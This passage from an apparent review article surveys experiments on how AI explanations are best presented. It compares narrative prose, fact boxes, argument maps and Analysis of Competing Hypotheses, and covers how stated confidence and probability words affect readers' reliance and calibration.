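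The content of the explanations may be why they helped so little. One concerned a 28-year-old manager with large capital gains who worked only 28 hours a week. Her short hours were a reason to doubt the prediction that she earned more than $108,000, but every version gave a reason to discount them. The neutral one mentioned that executives often receive bonuses, the persuasive one suggested a high hourly wage, and the extreme one called her hours "a strategic choice". The table already listed her hours, so the prose mostly added an interpretation. None of the versions gave the share of part-time managers who earn that much, which would have helped a reader test the prediction.

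That neutral explanation was also a numbered list of six factors. The experiment's "narrative" explanations therefore included some text that was not continuous prose, including in the condition where reliance rose most clearly.

### Prose advice on screening innovations

People often have to make judgements that can't be checked against a correct answer. MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises, rejects about half of its applicants in a first round of screening. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real submissions to its 2024 challenge on health equity. The screeners were 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 students and recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates.

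Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, GPT-4's recommendations to pass or reject the application on each of five criteria, or the same recommendations with a written rationale for each. Everyone could read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

MIT Solve's staff considered three of the criteria factual, such as whether the applicants had at least a prototype. The other two called for judgement, such as whether a submission was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often people passed submissions for each AI recommendation.

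| AI's recommendation | Passed without AI | Passed with recommendation only | Passed with recommendation and prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 40.7% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The AI's narrative explanations made a difference only when it rejected a submission on a matter of judgement. People could check the application for a missing prototype, but they had no similar way to check whether an idea was "good enough". Experts were no less susceptible to the explanations than non-experts.

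Some of these rejections also depended on where the researchers set the AI's pass mark. They chose 75% on each criterion so that the AI would reject more than half of the submissions, and they acknowledge that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Someone reading a fluent rationale for a rejection could easily miss that the submission would have passed if the pass mark had been slightly lower.

The team tested whether the advice improved decisions by comparing the decisions with independent experts' ratings. Its accounts of the result differ. In the paper on the experiment, people who saw only recommendations chose better submissions than either of the other groups. In a conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and colleagues (2025) report that both AI groups did better than people without AI. The latest abstract, for a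 November 2026 talk listed in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*, again reports an improvement only for recommendations without prose. In all three accounts, adding prose to the recommendations did not improve decisions. It remains unclear whether people who read the prose did better than people without AI.

The latest abstract reports that prose explanations led people to reject more submissions that the experts would have passed. People who read the explanations were also less likely to override the AI when it was wrong, because they relied on the text instead of checking for themselves. The conference abstract reports that people followed the AI's recommendations more often when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Such consistency is weak evidence that the rationales are correct, since the same model wrote all of them from the same application.

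*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas. That is reasonable when the screeners have the whole application in front of them. But someone who asks a chatbot about moderate drinking doesn't have the evidence at hand, so an answer without reasons would give them nothing to check.

### A continuous account or answers on request

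Marusich's and Lane's teams both compared prose explanations with no explanation, so their studies cannot show whether prose is worse than another way of presenting the same reasons. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024) compares two formats. Its 39 participants learned about the data behind an AI hiring tool, either by reading a continuous account or by choosing questions to get the same information, and then wrote critiques of the tool. The researchers called the continuous account a "data story", but it was a narrative mainly in the second sense.

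People who read the account connected several problems and considered the system as a whole. They also drew conclusions the text had not stated. People who chose questions wrote more precise critiques and felt more in control, but they investigated only what they already suspected and missed other problems.

The narrative account may have done better partly because its readers had all the information in front of them, while the other group saw only the answers they requested. A third group given all the questions and answers on one page would have shown how much the continuous prose contributed. With 39 participants, the study is better evidence that format can matter than it is of the size of the effect.

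The results still suggest that it makes sense for an AI system to start with a short continuous account and let the reader ask about the details. Someone who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism may not know to ask how researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children, but can ask once the account has mentioned the comparison.

### Conversational style

An answer can also sound like a conversation without being a narrative in either sense. In research at Penn State, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this style with 477 people who thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. As McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, each person sent the assistant one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.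 People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The style might make both more credible, which could help readers on average if the assistant were usually right.

The researchers also varied how people could verify the information. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, as nearly half of those given the choice did. People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the results from those who had to click are stronger evidence that clicking lowers trust. The icon's lack of effect on trust is still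 informative because many chatbots rely on a similar standing notice that they can make mistakes.

### The case for and against prose

An invented passage about the later school day makes it easier to weigh the arguments:

> Teenagers' body clocks run late, so an 8 o'clock start cuts into the sleep they need to learn. When the town moved the start to 9, pupils slept 35 minutes longer on school nights, and lateness fell by a third. Within a year the exam pass rate rose from 61% to 68%, because rested pupils learn more.

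Even if all the figures are correct, the passage leaves out what happened in neighbouring towns, which kept the 8 o'clock start. Their pass rate rose from 60% to 67% in the same year, after the exam board lowered the pass mark. Both increases were seven points, so there is no sign that the later start improved results.

Defenders of prose can point out that the passage is easy to understand. A list with "35 minutes" and "seven points" on separate lines would leave readers to work out how the two might be connected. The passage explains the supposed connection, and it also lets readers infer that if sleep caused the improvement, the pupils who gained the most sleep should have improved the most. A careful reader could then ask whether they did.

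An earlier study by Martens and colleagues (2025), which Marusich and colleagues cite, supports this defence. When language models turned numerical explanations of AI predictions into prose, people understood the AI's reasoning much better, and about nine in ten found the prose more convincing than the numbers alone. The gain in understanding counts in favour of prose, but the gain in persuasiveness is weaker support, because the passage about the school day is convincing too.

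The problem with this explanation is that it seems complete. It covers all the evidence readers know about, because they have no figures from other towns. It is also coherent and mentions no rival explanation, so it meets all three of Pennington and Hastie's conditions for confidence. The phrase "Exam results followed" also leaves it unclear whether the results only came after the earlier events or were caused by them.

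Language models readily write narrative explanations. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examines how three models explained unusual readings in data from people's personal devices. All three models gave explanations that went beyond the evidence in all three datasets. For instance, they attributed unusual sleep to stress or fatigue. One dataset seemed risky because it contained many details that suggested a story but did not show what had caused the readings. Giving a model more evidence may therefore make its explanations sound better without making them better founded.

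The missing comparison would be just as damaging in a list, but continuous prose probably makes the omission harder to notice, because the sentences flow smoothly and nothing marks where the comparison belongs. None of these experiments tested that directly.

Prose can also include the comparison. A better version of the passage would replace its last two sentences with these:

> The pass rate rose from 61% to 68%, but it rose just as much in neighbouring towns that kept the old start time, because the exam board had lowered the pass mark. The later start gave pupils more sleep, but there is no sign yet that it improved their results.

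This version is nearly as easy to read, and the comparison now supports the conclusion instead of contradicting it. Adding "results in other towns may differ" to the original would not have worked as well, because the caveat would have been easy to overlook beside a well-connected account, like the evidence of the side that used witness order.

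## Tables, argument maps and other structured explanations

The passage about the later school day misled readers because nothing in it showed that a comparison with other towns was missing. A structured explanation, such as a table, list or diagram, separates claims, evidence and the relations between them, which can make such a gap easier to spot. The main forms draw readers' attention to different things.

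### What each form makes visible

A summary table usually has a row for each outcome and a column for each option. The best-known kind in medicine is the fact box, a short table of a treatment's benefits and harms. It gives the number of people out of 100 or 1,000 who had each outcome with the treatment and without it. The school argument fits a table of the same kind:

| | Town that moved to a 9 a.m. start | Neighbouring towns that kept 8 a.m. |
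|---|---|---|
| Pass rate before | 61% | 60% |
| Pass rate a year later | 68% | 67% |
| Extra sleep on school nights | 35 minutes | Not measured |

The rows show that the pass rate rose by seven points in both places. Without the last column, the table would compare nothing, which a careful reader might notice. But the table doesn't explain why the pass rate rose, or what follows if it rose everywhere.

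In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme for showing how evidence leads to a conclusion. Its main parts are the claim, the grounds (the facts offered in support), the warrant that connects the grounds to the claim, and the rebuttal, which states when the warrant would fail. In the school example, the claim is that the later start improved results, and the grounds are that the pass rate rose from 61% to 68%. The warrant, which the original passage never stated, is that a rise after a change in school hours is due to the change. The warrant looks doubtful once it is written down, and the obvious rebuttal is that something else may have raised results that year.

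An argument map can show several such arguments at once. Each claim has its own box, or node, and links mark whether one claim supports another or objects to it. In plain text, indentation can stand in for the links:

- The later start improved exam results.
  - Support: Pupils slept 35 minutes longer on school nights, and rested pupils learn more.
  - Support: The pass rate rose from 61% to 68%.
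    - Objection: It rose just as much in neighbouring towns that kept the old start time.
      - Support: The exam board had lowered the pass mark for everyone.

The map shows that the objection applies only to what the exam figures prove, not to the figures themselves or to the point about sleep. The table shows neither, but it makes the figures much easier to compare. A map can also mislead, because two supporting claims look equally strong when they are side by side in boxes of the same size.

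A system can also list the evidence for and against each possible answer. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this "evaluative AI" and prefers it to recommending one answer and then defending it. He worries that people who see only one recommendation may accept it blindly and never learn about the alternatives. *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models* illustrates the difference with a system that classifies job advertisements. A conventional system labels an advertisement "data engineer" and names the words that led to that label. An evaluative one offers "data engineer", "data scientist" and "software engineer", gives the points for and against each, and leaves the choice to the user.

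Someone still has to decide what counts as a point in favour. Ermellino and colleagues give each feature of an advertisement a score between −1 and 1, and sort the features using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. With a cut-off of 0.2, a word that scored 0.21 would appear as a reason in favour, while one that scored 0.19 would count as neutral. The user would see the two words in different lists without knowing how close their scores were.

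Evaluative AI suits the dispute over moderate drinking better than the question of whether vaccines cause autism. Listing points for and against a link with autism, with no verdict, would create false balance. Even where the dispute is real, leaving the choice to the user has a drawback. Si and colleagues' pairs of opposing texts, which worked on a similar principle, protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes but also made them miss some of its right answers.

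### Trials of fact boxes

Fact boxes have the best experimental support of these forms. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that, in randomised trials, people given a fact box understood more and made better-informed choices than people given standard drug information. Steven Woloshin, who co-wrote the paper, developed the box with Lisa Schwartz. Their box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, states that the two main trials together showed no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

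A patient who learns from a table benefits from both the information and the format. To separate the two effects, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 British adults the same facts in either a fact box or prose. Half read about antibiotics for children's ear infections and half about flu vaccines for older people. They could look at the summary while answering 12 questions, such as how many children out of 100 had a ruptured eardrum after taking antibiotics.

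People with the fact box answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for prose, or a little over one more question out of 12. The advantage was similar at every level of education. About six weeks later, without the summary, the two groups remembered nearly the same amount (29.8% and 27.7%). The box made no difference to trust or to how informed people felt. It also did not significantly affect whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative (63% with the box and 61% with prose).

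About 8% of those who left comments mistook "out of 100" for the number of people studied, and many of them objected that this was too few. An AI system that uses this format should also give the actual number of participants.

Sentences can do as well as a table on some questions. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* (Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 397 people read information about an invented drug. High blood sugar affected 16 in 100 people who took the drug and 13 in 100 who did not, so the drug caused three cases in 100. The standard leaflet called this side effect "very common" and gave no figures for people who didn't take the drug. Its readers therefore lacked the information needed to work out how many cases the drug caused, and fewer than 3% gave the right number.

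A plain fact box raised this to 55%, and sentences with the same numbers raised it to 82%. For anaemia, which was equally common with and without the drug, the order reversed, and 57% of people with the box answered correctly compared with 24% of those with sentences. Mühlbauer and colleagues did not design the experiment to rank these formats, so the reversal may be due to chance. The experiment does show that much of an apparent benefit of tables can come from simply including the comparison.

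Few good trials have tested fact boxes so far. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension*, a German guideline on health information found only two small randomised trials to include and gave no clear recommendation.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Long before Miller proposed evaluative AI, Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop intelligence analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help to choose between them, so the analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

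In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 intelligence analysts. Half had just learned ACH and used it to judge the probabilities of rival hypotheses, while the rest used no particular method. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%. In a 2019 paper, also on 50 analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that people trained in ACH skipped some of its steps and that the evidence on whether it reduced bias was mixed.

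One possible reason for the poor results is that a mark in a table doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Suppose there are two more findings from the town with the later start: grades improved most in the subjects taught first thing in the morning, and the pupils who gained the most sleep improved slightly more than the others. Say each finding is 1.5 times as likely if the later start raised results as it is if the lower pass mark explains the whole rise. The equal rise in neighbouring towns is ten times as likely if the lower pass mark is the whole explanation.

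The pass mark now has two findings against it and the later start has only one, so a simple count favours the later start. If the findings are independent, multiplying the ratios gives

1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 10 = 0.225,

which means that the evidence favours the pass mark by more than four to one. Heuer did tell analysts to look for evidence that separates the hypotheses, but pluses and minuses give them nowhere to record how well it does so. An AI system that lists evidence for and against each answer could make the same mistake, and should at least say which item matters most.

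In these experiments, analysts filled in the table themselves. Reading a table filled in by an AI system takes less work, but gives the reader less reason to think about each entry.

### Argument maps in teaching

Most research on argument maps comes from education. In 2026, Fairleigh Dickinson University announced that professor Jeeho Ryoo and three colleagues had combined 14 studies of argument visualisation in higher education and found that the tools improved students' critical thinking and academic writing. The benefits were greatest for students learning English as a foreign language and for those who used the tools in focused, guided lessons instead of throughout a course. The announcement gives no effect sizes.

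Students in argument-mapping courses usually learn to draw the maps themselves, with a teacher's help. Someone who asks a chatbot about alcohol gets a finished map without any training, and probably spends only a minute or two reading it. Studies of these courses are a reason to test argument maps in AI answers, but they don't show whether the maps would help there.

### Graphionale: the same explanation as text and as a map

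*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. GPT-5.4 wrote each explanation as an argument map, and the researchers' software then produced a text version with the same content. The text had headings and bullet points, as many chatbot answers do, so the experiment compared two structured formats and did not test continuous prose.

The 204 participants each saw one format and worked on one kind of task. About half answered verbal logic questions, such as working out when someone could have gone to the park from a list of where they were at other times. The others solved visual puzzles like those Cohen and colleagues used. Participants answered each question, read the AI's explanation, and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 explanations supported a wrong answer, and four of those were for hard questions.

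The table shows how results with the map differed from results with text. The first three rows are in percentage points. Wang and colleagues call overreliance "over-trust" and error recovery "error correction".

| | Logic questions | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on wrong explanations | −14.4 | No significant change |
| Rejection of right explanations | No significant change | +18.6 |
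| Error recovery | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Satisfaction (rating points) | −0.76 | +0.74 |

Maps helped people catch the AI's mistakes on hard logic questions, but not on easy ones. On the hard questions, overreliance fell by 19.9 points and error recovery rose by 18.2 points. On both easy and hard visual puzzles, maps led people to reject more of the AI's right answers and correct fewer of its wrong ones.

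People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. Those who read maps of logic questions found them harder to use than text readers found the text, and felt they had learned less. For visual puzzles, map readers found the explanations more engaging and more helpful than text readers did. They also spent less time on each puzzle (28 seconds, compared with 37 for text), so the maps may have made them feel they understood without needing to check.

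Different kinds of mistakes may explain the reversal. Before the experiment, two people examined 60 maps that argued for wrong answers. In the logic questions, the usual fault was a wrong conclusion drawn from sound evidence. False statements were especially common in the visual puzzles. A map draws attention to the links between claims, so it can expose a bad inference. But it doesn't make a false statement such as "the third shape is grey" easier to spot, because the reader still has to check it against the picture. Participants asked for help with this, such as highlights on the images.

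The benefit on logic questions was also concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and there were signs that maps also made these people more likely to reject right explanations. A third of the explanations in the study were wrong, which gave maps many chances to help. With a system that is wrong one time in ten, a 14.4-point drop in overreliance would mean that people accept about 1.4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. If their rejection rate for the 90 right answers also rose by 1.6 points, the gain would disappear.

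### Planted errors in school mathematics

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 university students to check AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, judged whether each was correct, and named the faulty step in any they thought was wrong.

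| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students did significantly better with all three interactive formats than with plain text. They also worked a few seconds faster, but this could easily be due to chance. The paper reports the same overall statistical test result for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the separate comparisons between formats are better evidence.

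Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the graph also made students suspicious of good reasoning, as maps did on visual puzzles. Whether students found the faulty step is a better measure, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually be wrong.

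The graph scored 12 points higher than the plain text (85.6% against 73.5%), but the interactive text, which had no graph, accounts for seven of those points. It added several features, including a summary of the problem beside the solution, a colour for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps. The graph scored five points higher than the interactive text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results are therefore good evidence that the features help as a package, but only weak evidence that the graph added something.

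Wang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of layout either. Readers could open and close branches of their maps, and each box showed a few key words until the reader pointed at it to see the full sentence. Any benefit could therefore have come from the links, the short labels or the controls. Brick's trial, which had no such controls, provides the clearest evidence for structure alone. An experiment to separate structure from interactivity in argument maps would need four groups: fixed text, interactive text, fixed maps and interactive maps.

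### Comparing two lines of reasoning

Contested questions often call for comparing two arguments that reach different answers. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows where such arguments diverge. Four language models each reason through a question three times. Another model breaks the 12 attempts into steps, merges the steps that match, and draws a graph of the best-supported route to each answer.

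In a small test, 18 students looked for the central step behind the majority's answer and for the point where the two sides diverged. They were right 82% of the time with the graph, 82% with a tally of votes and the 12 full texts, and 79% with the transcript of a debate between models. They were fastest with the graph, taking a median of 3.4 minutes per question, compared with 5.1 with the tally and texts and 4.4 with the debate, and 14 of the 18 preferred it. Part of the time saved probably came from having less to read, because the graph left out most of the 12 texts. The students didn't have to decide which side was right, so the test didn't measure error recovery.

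The graph gives each step a weight, which readers could easily mistake for the probability that the step is true. The weight is the share of attempts that include the step, multiplied by the average weight of its premises. If eight of the 12 attempts include a step, and its premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step gets a weight of 0.33. The weight measures agreement between attempts, so a false step can get a high weight if the models make the same mistake.

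In one tax question, the models had to decide whether a law covering the child of a taxpayer's brother or sister applied to Alice's relationship to Bob. Eight attempts wrongly took Alice to be the taxpayer and answered no. The other four correctly took Bob to be the taxpayer and Alice to be his brother's daughter. Besides the eight-to-four split that a tally would give, the graph shows that the answer depends on who the taxpayer is, which a reader can look up. An AI system that disagrees with a guideline panel could use the same layout to show the one step on which they differ.

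### How far the results carry over

Logic questions and school mathematics have right answers, and readers can check them using only what is on the page. In Zhou's experiment, each bad solution also had exactly one faulty step. Many contested questions have none of these features. If an argument that alcohol protects the heart misleads only by leaving out half the studies, a map of that argument will contain no faulty link.

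Readers of a contested answer also have to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. No experiment on AI-generated maps tested that judgment, and ACH, the method closest to this task, did not help. Wang and colleagues warn that their questions were well structured, while real ones often involve ambiguity and trade-offs between values that don't break down into separate steps.

People also care more about vaccines than about the order of seven objects on a shelf. In Brick's trial, those who already thought well of vaccines understood the flu summary somewhat better (a correlation of 0.22), perhaps because they more easily took in figures that matched their views. This trial is the closest to a contested question because it used real treatments and evidence from systematic reviews. But it measured whether people understood the figures, and someone can correctly read that a vaccine prevents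 a certain number of cases and still doubt the studies behind the number.

So we can probably learn something from the puzzles about one part of a contested answer, the steps from stated premises to a conclusion. To judge the choice and strength of the premises, readers need other help, such as a search that covers both sides and a rating of the certainty of the evidence.

### Choosing between prose and structure

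The case for tables is the strongest. When a question requires comparing numbers, such as the benefits and harms of a treatment, a table helps people with all levels of education find and compare them. An argument map seems worth offering to readers who want to check a long chain of reasoning in words, but most people who ask a quick question probably won't make the effort to use one. If the evidence is a picture, such as a scan, it makes more sense to mark the picture than to describe it in a map's boxes.

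Prose is better suited to people new to a question, because they don't yet know which comparisons matter. In the study of the AI hiring tool, readers of a continuous account connected problems that people who picked their own questions missed. Prose can also explain why one piece of evidence outweighs another, which is hard to fit into a table cell or a box in an argument map. But fluent prose can hide gaps in an argument, and in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, added explanations raised reliance without improving accuracy.

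A structured answer can also mislead. The guideline panel's double-counted trial could appear as two boxes that both support the treatment, making the argument look stronger than it is. Short labels may also drop the words that limit a claim. "Moderate drinkers die at a lower rate, partly because they differ from abstainers in other ways" could become "Moderate drinking → fewer deaths", which turns an observation into a causal claim.

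Readers' preferences aren't enough to decide which format to use. Brick's participants found the fact box more engaging and also understood it better, but Wang's participants preferred whichever format served them worse. One reason may be that catching a mistake is unpleasant, and a format that hides mistakes spares readers that annoyance. Nearly a quarter of the people who read maps of logic questions linked their confidence in the design to the AI's accuracy, and one complained that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic".

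Preferences also depend on the setting. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations for a smartwatch assistant's suggestions on 44 people. Short structured explanations were quicker to read and made people more likely to accept the suggestions, but people were more satisfied with prose, which gave more detail. Clinicians also sometimes prefer text to graphics, according to an earlier study described in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025). Like satisfaction, acceptance is a poor guide to which format is better, because accepting a suggestion helps only when the suggestion is right.

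An answer can open with two or three sentences that give the verdict and the main reason, followed by a table or a map for readers who want to check. None of these experiments compared that combination with either part alone. The closest evidence comes from Mühlbauer's leaflets, one of which added instructions on how to read the fact box. With the instructions, about 70% of people correctly worked out how many cases of high blood sugar the drug caused, compared with 55% without them. But only 53% could say how many people who took the drug had high blood sugar, compared with 68% without the instructions, and many of the others gave the number caused by the drug instead. The instructions seem to have directed people to one figure at the expense of another, so the opening sentences of an answer need as much care as the table.

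For the invented guideline, a combined answer might begin like this:

> Nearly all specialists support this treatment, and they may well be right. But the panel seems to have counted one large trial twice, and counting it once would cut the estimated benefit by about half. The two entries are below.

| | Entry 7 in the panel's list | Entry 12 in the panel's list |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number | 0417 | 0417 |
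| Patients | 2,140 | 2,140 |
| Deaths with and without treatment | 61 and 94 | 61 and 94 |

A hurried reader can learn from the opening where the experts stand and why the system disagrees. A sceptical reader can use the table to see the match quickly and compare both entries with the panel's own list. An argument map would add little, because the dispute depends on a single fact. It would be more useful if the panel had replied that the two entries cover different groups of patients and the system had an answer, because readers would then have to track which objection applied to which claim.

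## Stating confidence so that readers end up calibrated

The invented answer about the treatment guideline includes the claim that the specialists "may well be right". But the table beneath it shows two matching registration numbers, and on the odds assumed earlier, a match leaves only about an 11% chance that the panel is right. The wording overstates that chance, but few readers would notice, because "may well" is compatible with almost any probability. To state confidence well, a system has to get the probability right and express it so that readers understand it as intended.

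### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of stated probabilities, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

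Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. If it always states 90%, its score is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

If it always states 70%, its score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The overconfident version does no better than a system that states 50% every time, which also scores 0.25. More generally, a system that is right with frequency *p* and always states *q* has a score of

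*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The score is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the system loses by exaggerating and also by hedging.

A calibrated system can still be uninformative. If a system states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is calibrated, but readers can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A second system with the same overall accuracy might state 90% on half its answers and 50% on the other half, and be right exactly that often in each half. It is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.17 rather than 0.21 (lower is better), and its readers can tell which answers to check more carefully.

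Good overall calibration can hide poor calibration on contested questions. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and gets 855 of 900 easy questions right but only 45 of 100 contested ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong on most of the contested questions. Current models seem prone to this kind of error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Developers should therefore report calibration on contested questions separately.

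### From the model's confidence to the reader's

Between the evidence and the reader's belief, confidence can go wrong in three places:

- The model's internal confidence may not match how often it is right.
- Its wording may not match its internal confidence.
- The reader's resulting confidence may not match how often the answers are right.

Internal confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer as it generates text. Researchers can sometimes extract this number, but ordinary readers see only the wording.

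*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. Across the two main experiments, 301 people read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

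With the models' usual explanations, people's estimates were much further from the truth than the models' internal confidence was. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, a difference in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

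Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would overestimate their accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

The second experiment varied the wording ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and the length of the explanations. People responded sensibly to the wording, but longer explanations also made them more confident. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The extra words did not help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An AI system that adds three paragraphs of background to a doubtful verdict may therefore raise readers' confidence without giving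 them a reason for it.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing the same data, keeping only the responses in which the two matched, so a new experiment would be stronger evidence. The matching did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They could better tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know enough to choose a better answer, so readers in that position need evidence as well as a warning.

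Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models sound more confident than they are partly because they are trained on human preferences, and partly because a model that has committed to an answer may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Words, numbers and hedges

Even when a system chooses its words carefully, readers may not interpret them as intended. The 2026 paper *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* draws on an older study in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. "Possible" is even less precise, since people use and understand it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "A possible side effect" may therefore sound more probable if the side effect is a stroke than if it is a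 headache.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people had in earlier studies, but gave most of them higher values. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. The experiment didn't test how models use these expressions in their own writing, but if they use "possible" the same way there, readers will often infer a lower probability than the model's estimate.

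The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) uses "likely" to mean a probability of 66% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100%, and "unlikely" 0% to 33%. A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, rates how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Like GRADE's levels, these ratings are not probabilities.

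The two scales distinguish situations that would look the same if reported as a single number. A fair coin has a well-understood 50% chance of landing heads, but someone with no idea whether a new drug works might also say 50%. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They also allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, which suits the conclusion that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism.

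The scheme has worked less well than its designers hoped. *Confident, likely, or both?* describes criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the difference between the scales is unclear. The public also misreads the likelihood terms. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 usable responses. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. This is partly because the IPCC's definitions depart from ordinary usage. In the pooled human data from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, "very likely" averages about 85%, which is outside the IPCC's range.

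Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, reports that putting numbers beside probability words raised agreement with the IPCC's definitions from 28% to 54%, which still left nearly half of the interpretations outside the intended range. The review also notes that people generally prefer to give probabilities in words and to receive them in numbers. Words are easier to defend afterwards, because a system that called something "likely" can claim to have been right whatever happens. If it gives figures such as 80% instead, it builds up a record that others can score.

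The wording of a probability can also affect whether readers think experts agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared terms such as "unlikely" with terms such as "a small probability". In the first experiment, people took both to mean a chance of between 15% and 19%. But 53% thought that a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% for "a small probability". In a later experiment, a numerical range of 10–33% also suggested more consensus than "unlikely" did. An AI system that calls a side effect "unlikely" could therefore leave readers thinking that experts are divided about it. Saying "about a 10% chance, and specialists agree on this" makes that mistake less likely.

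### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

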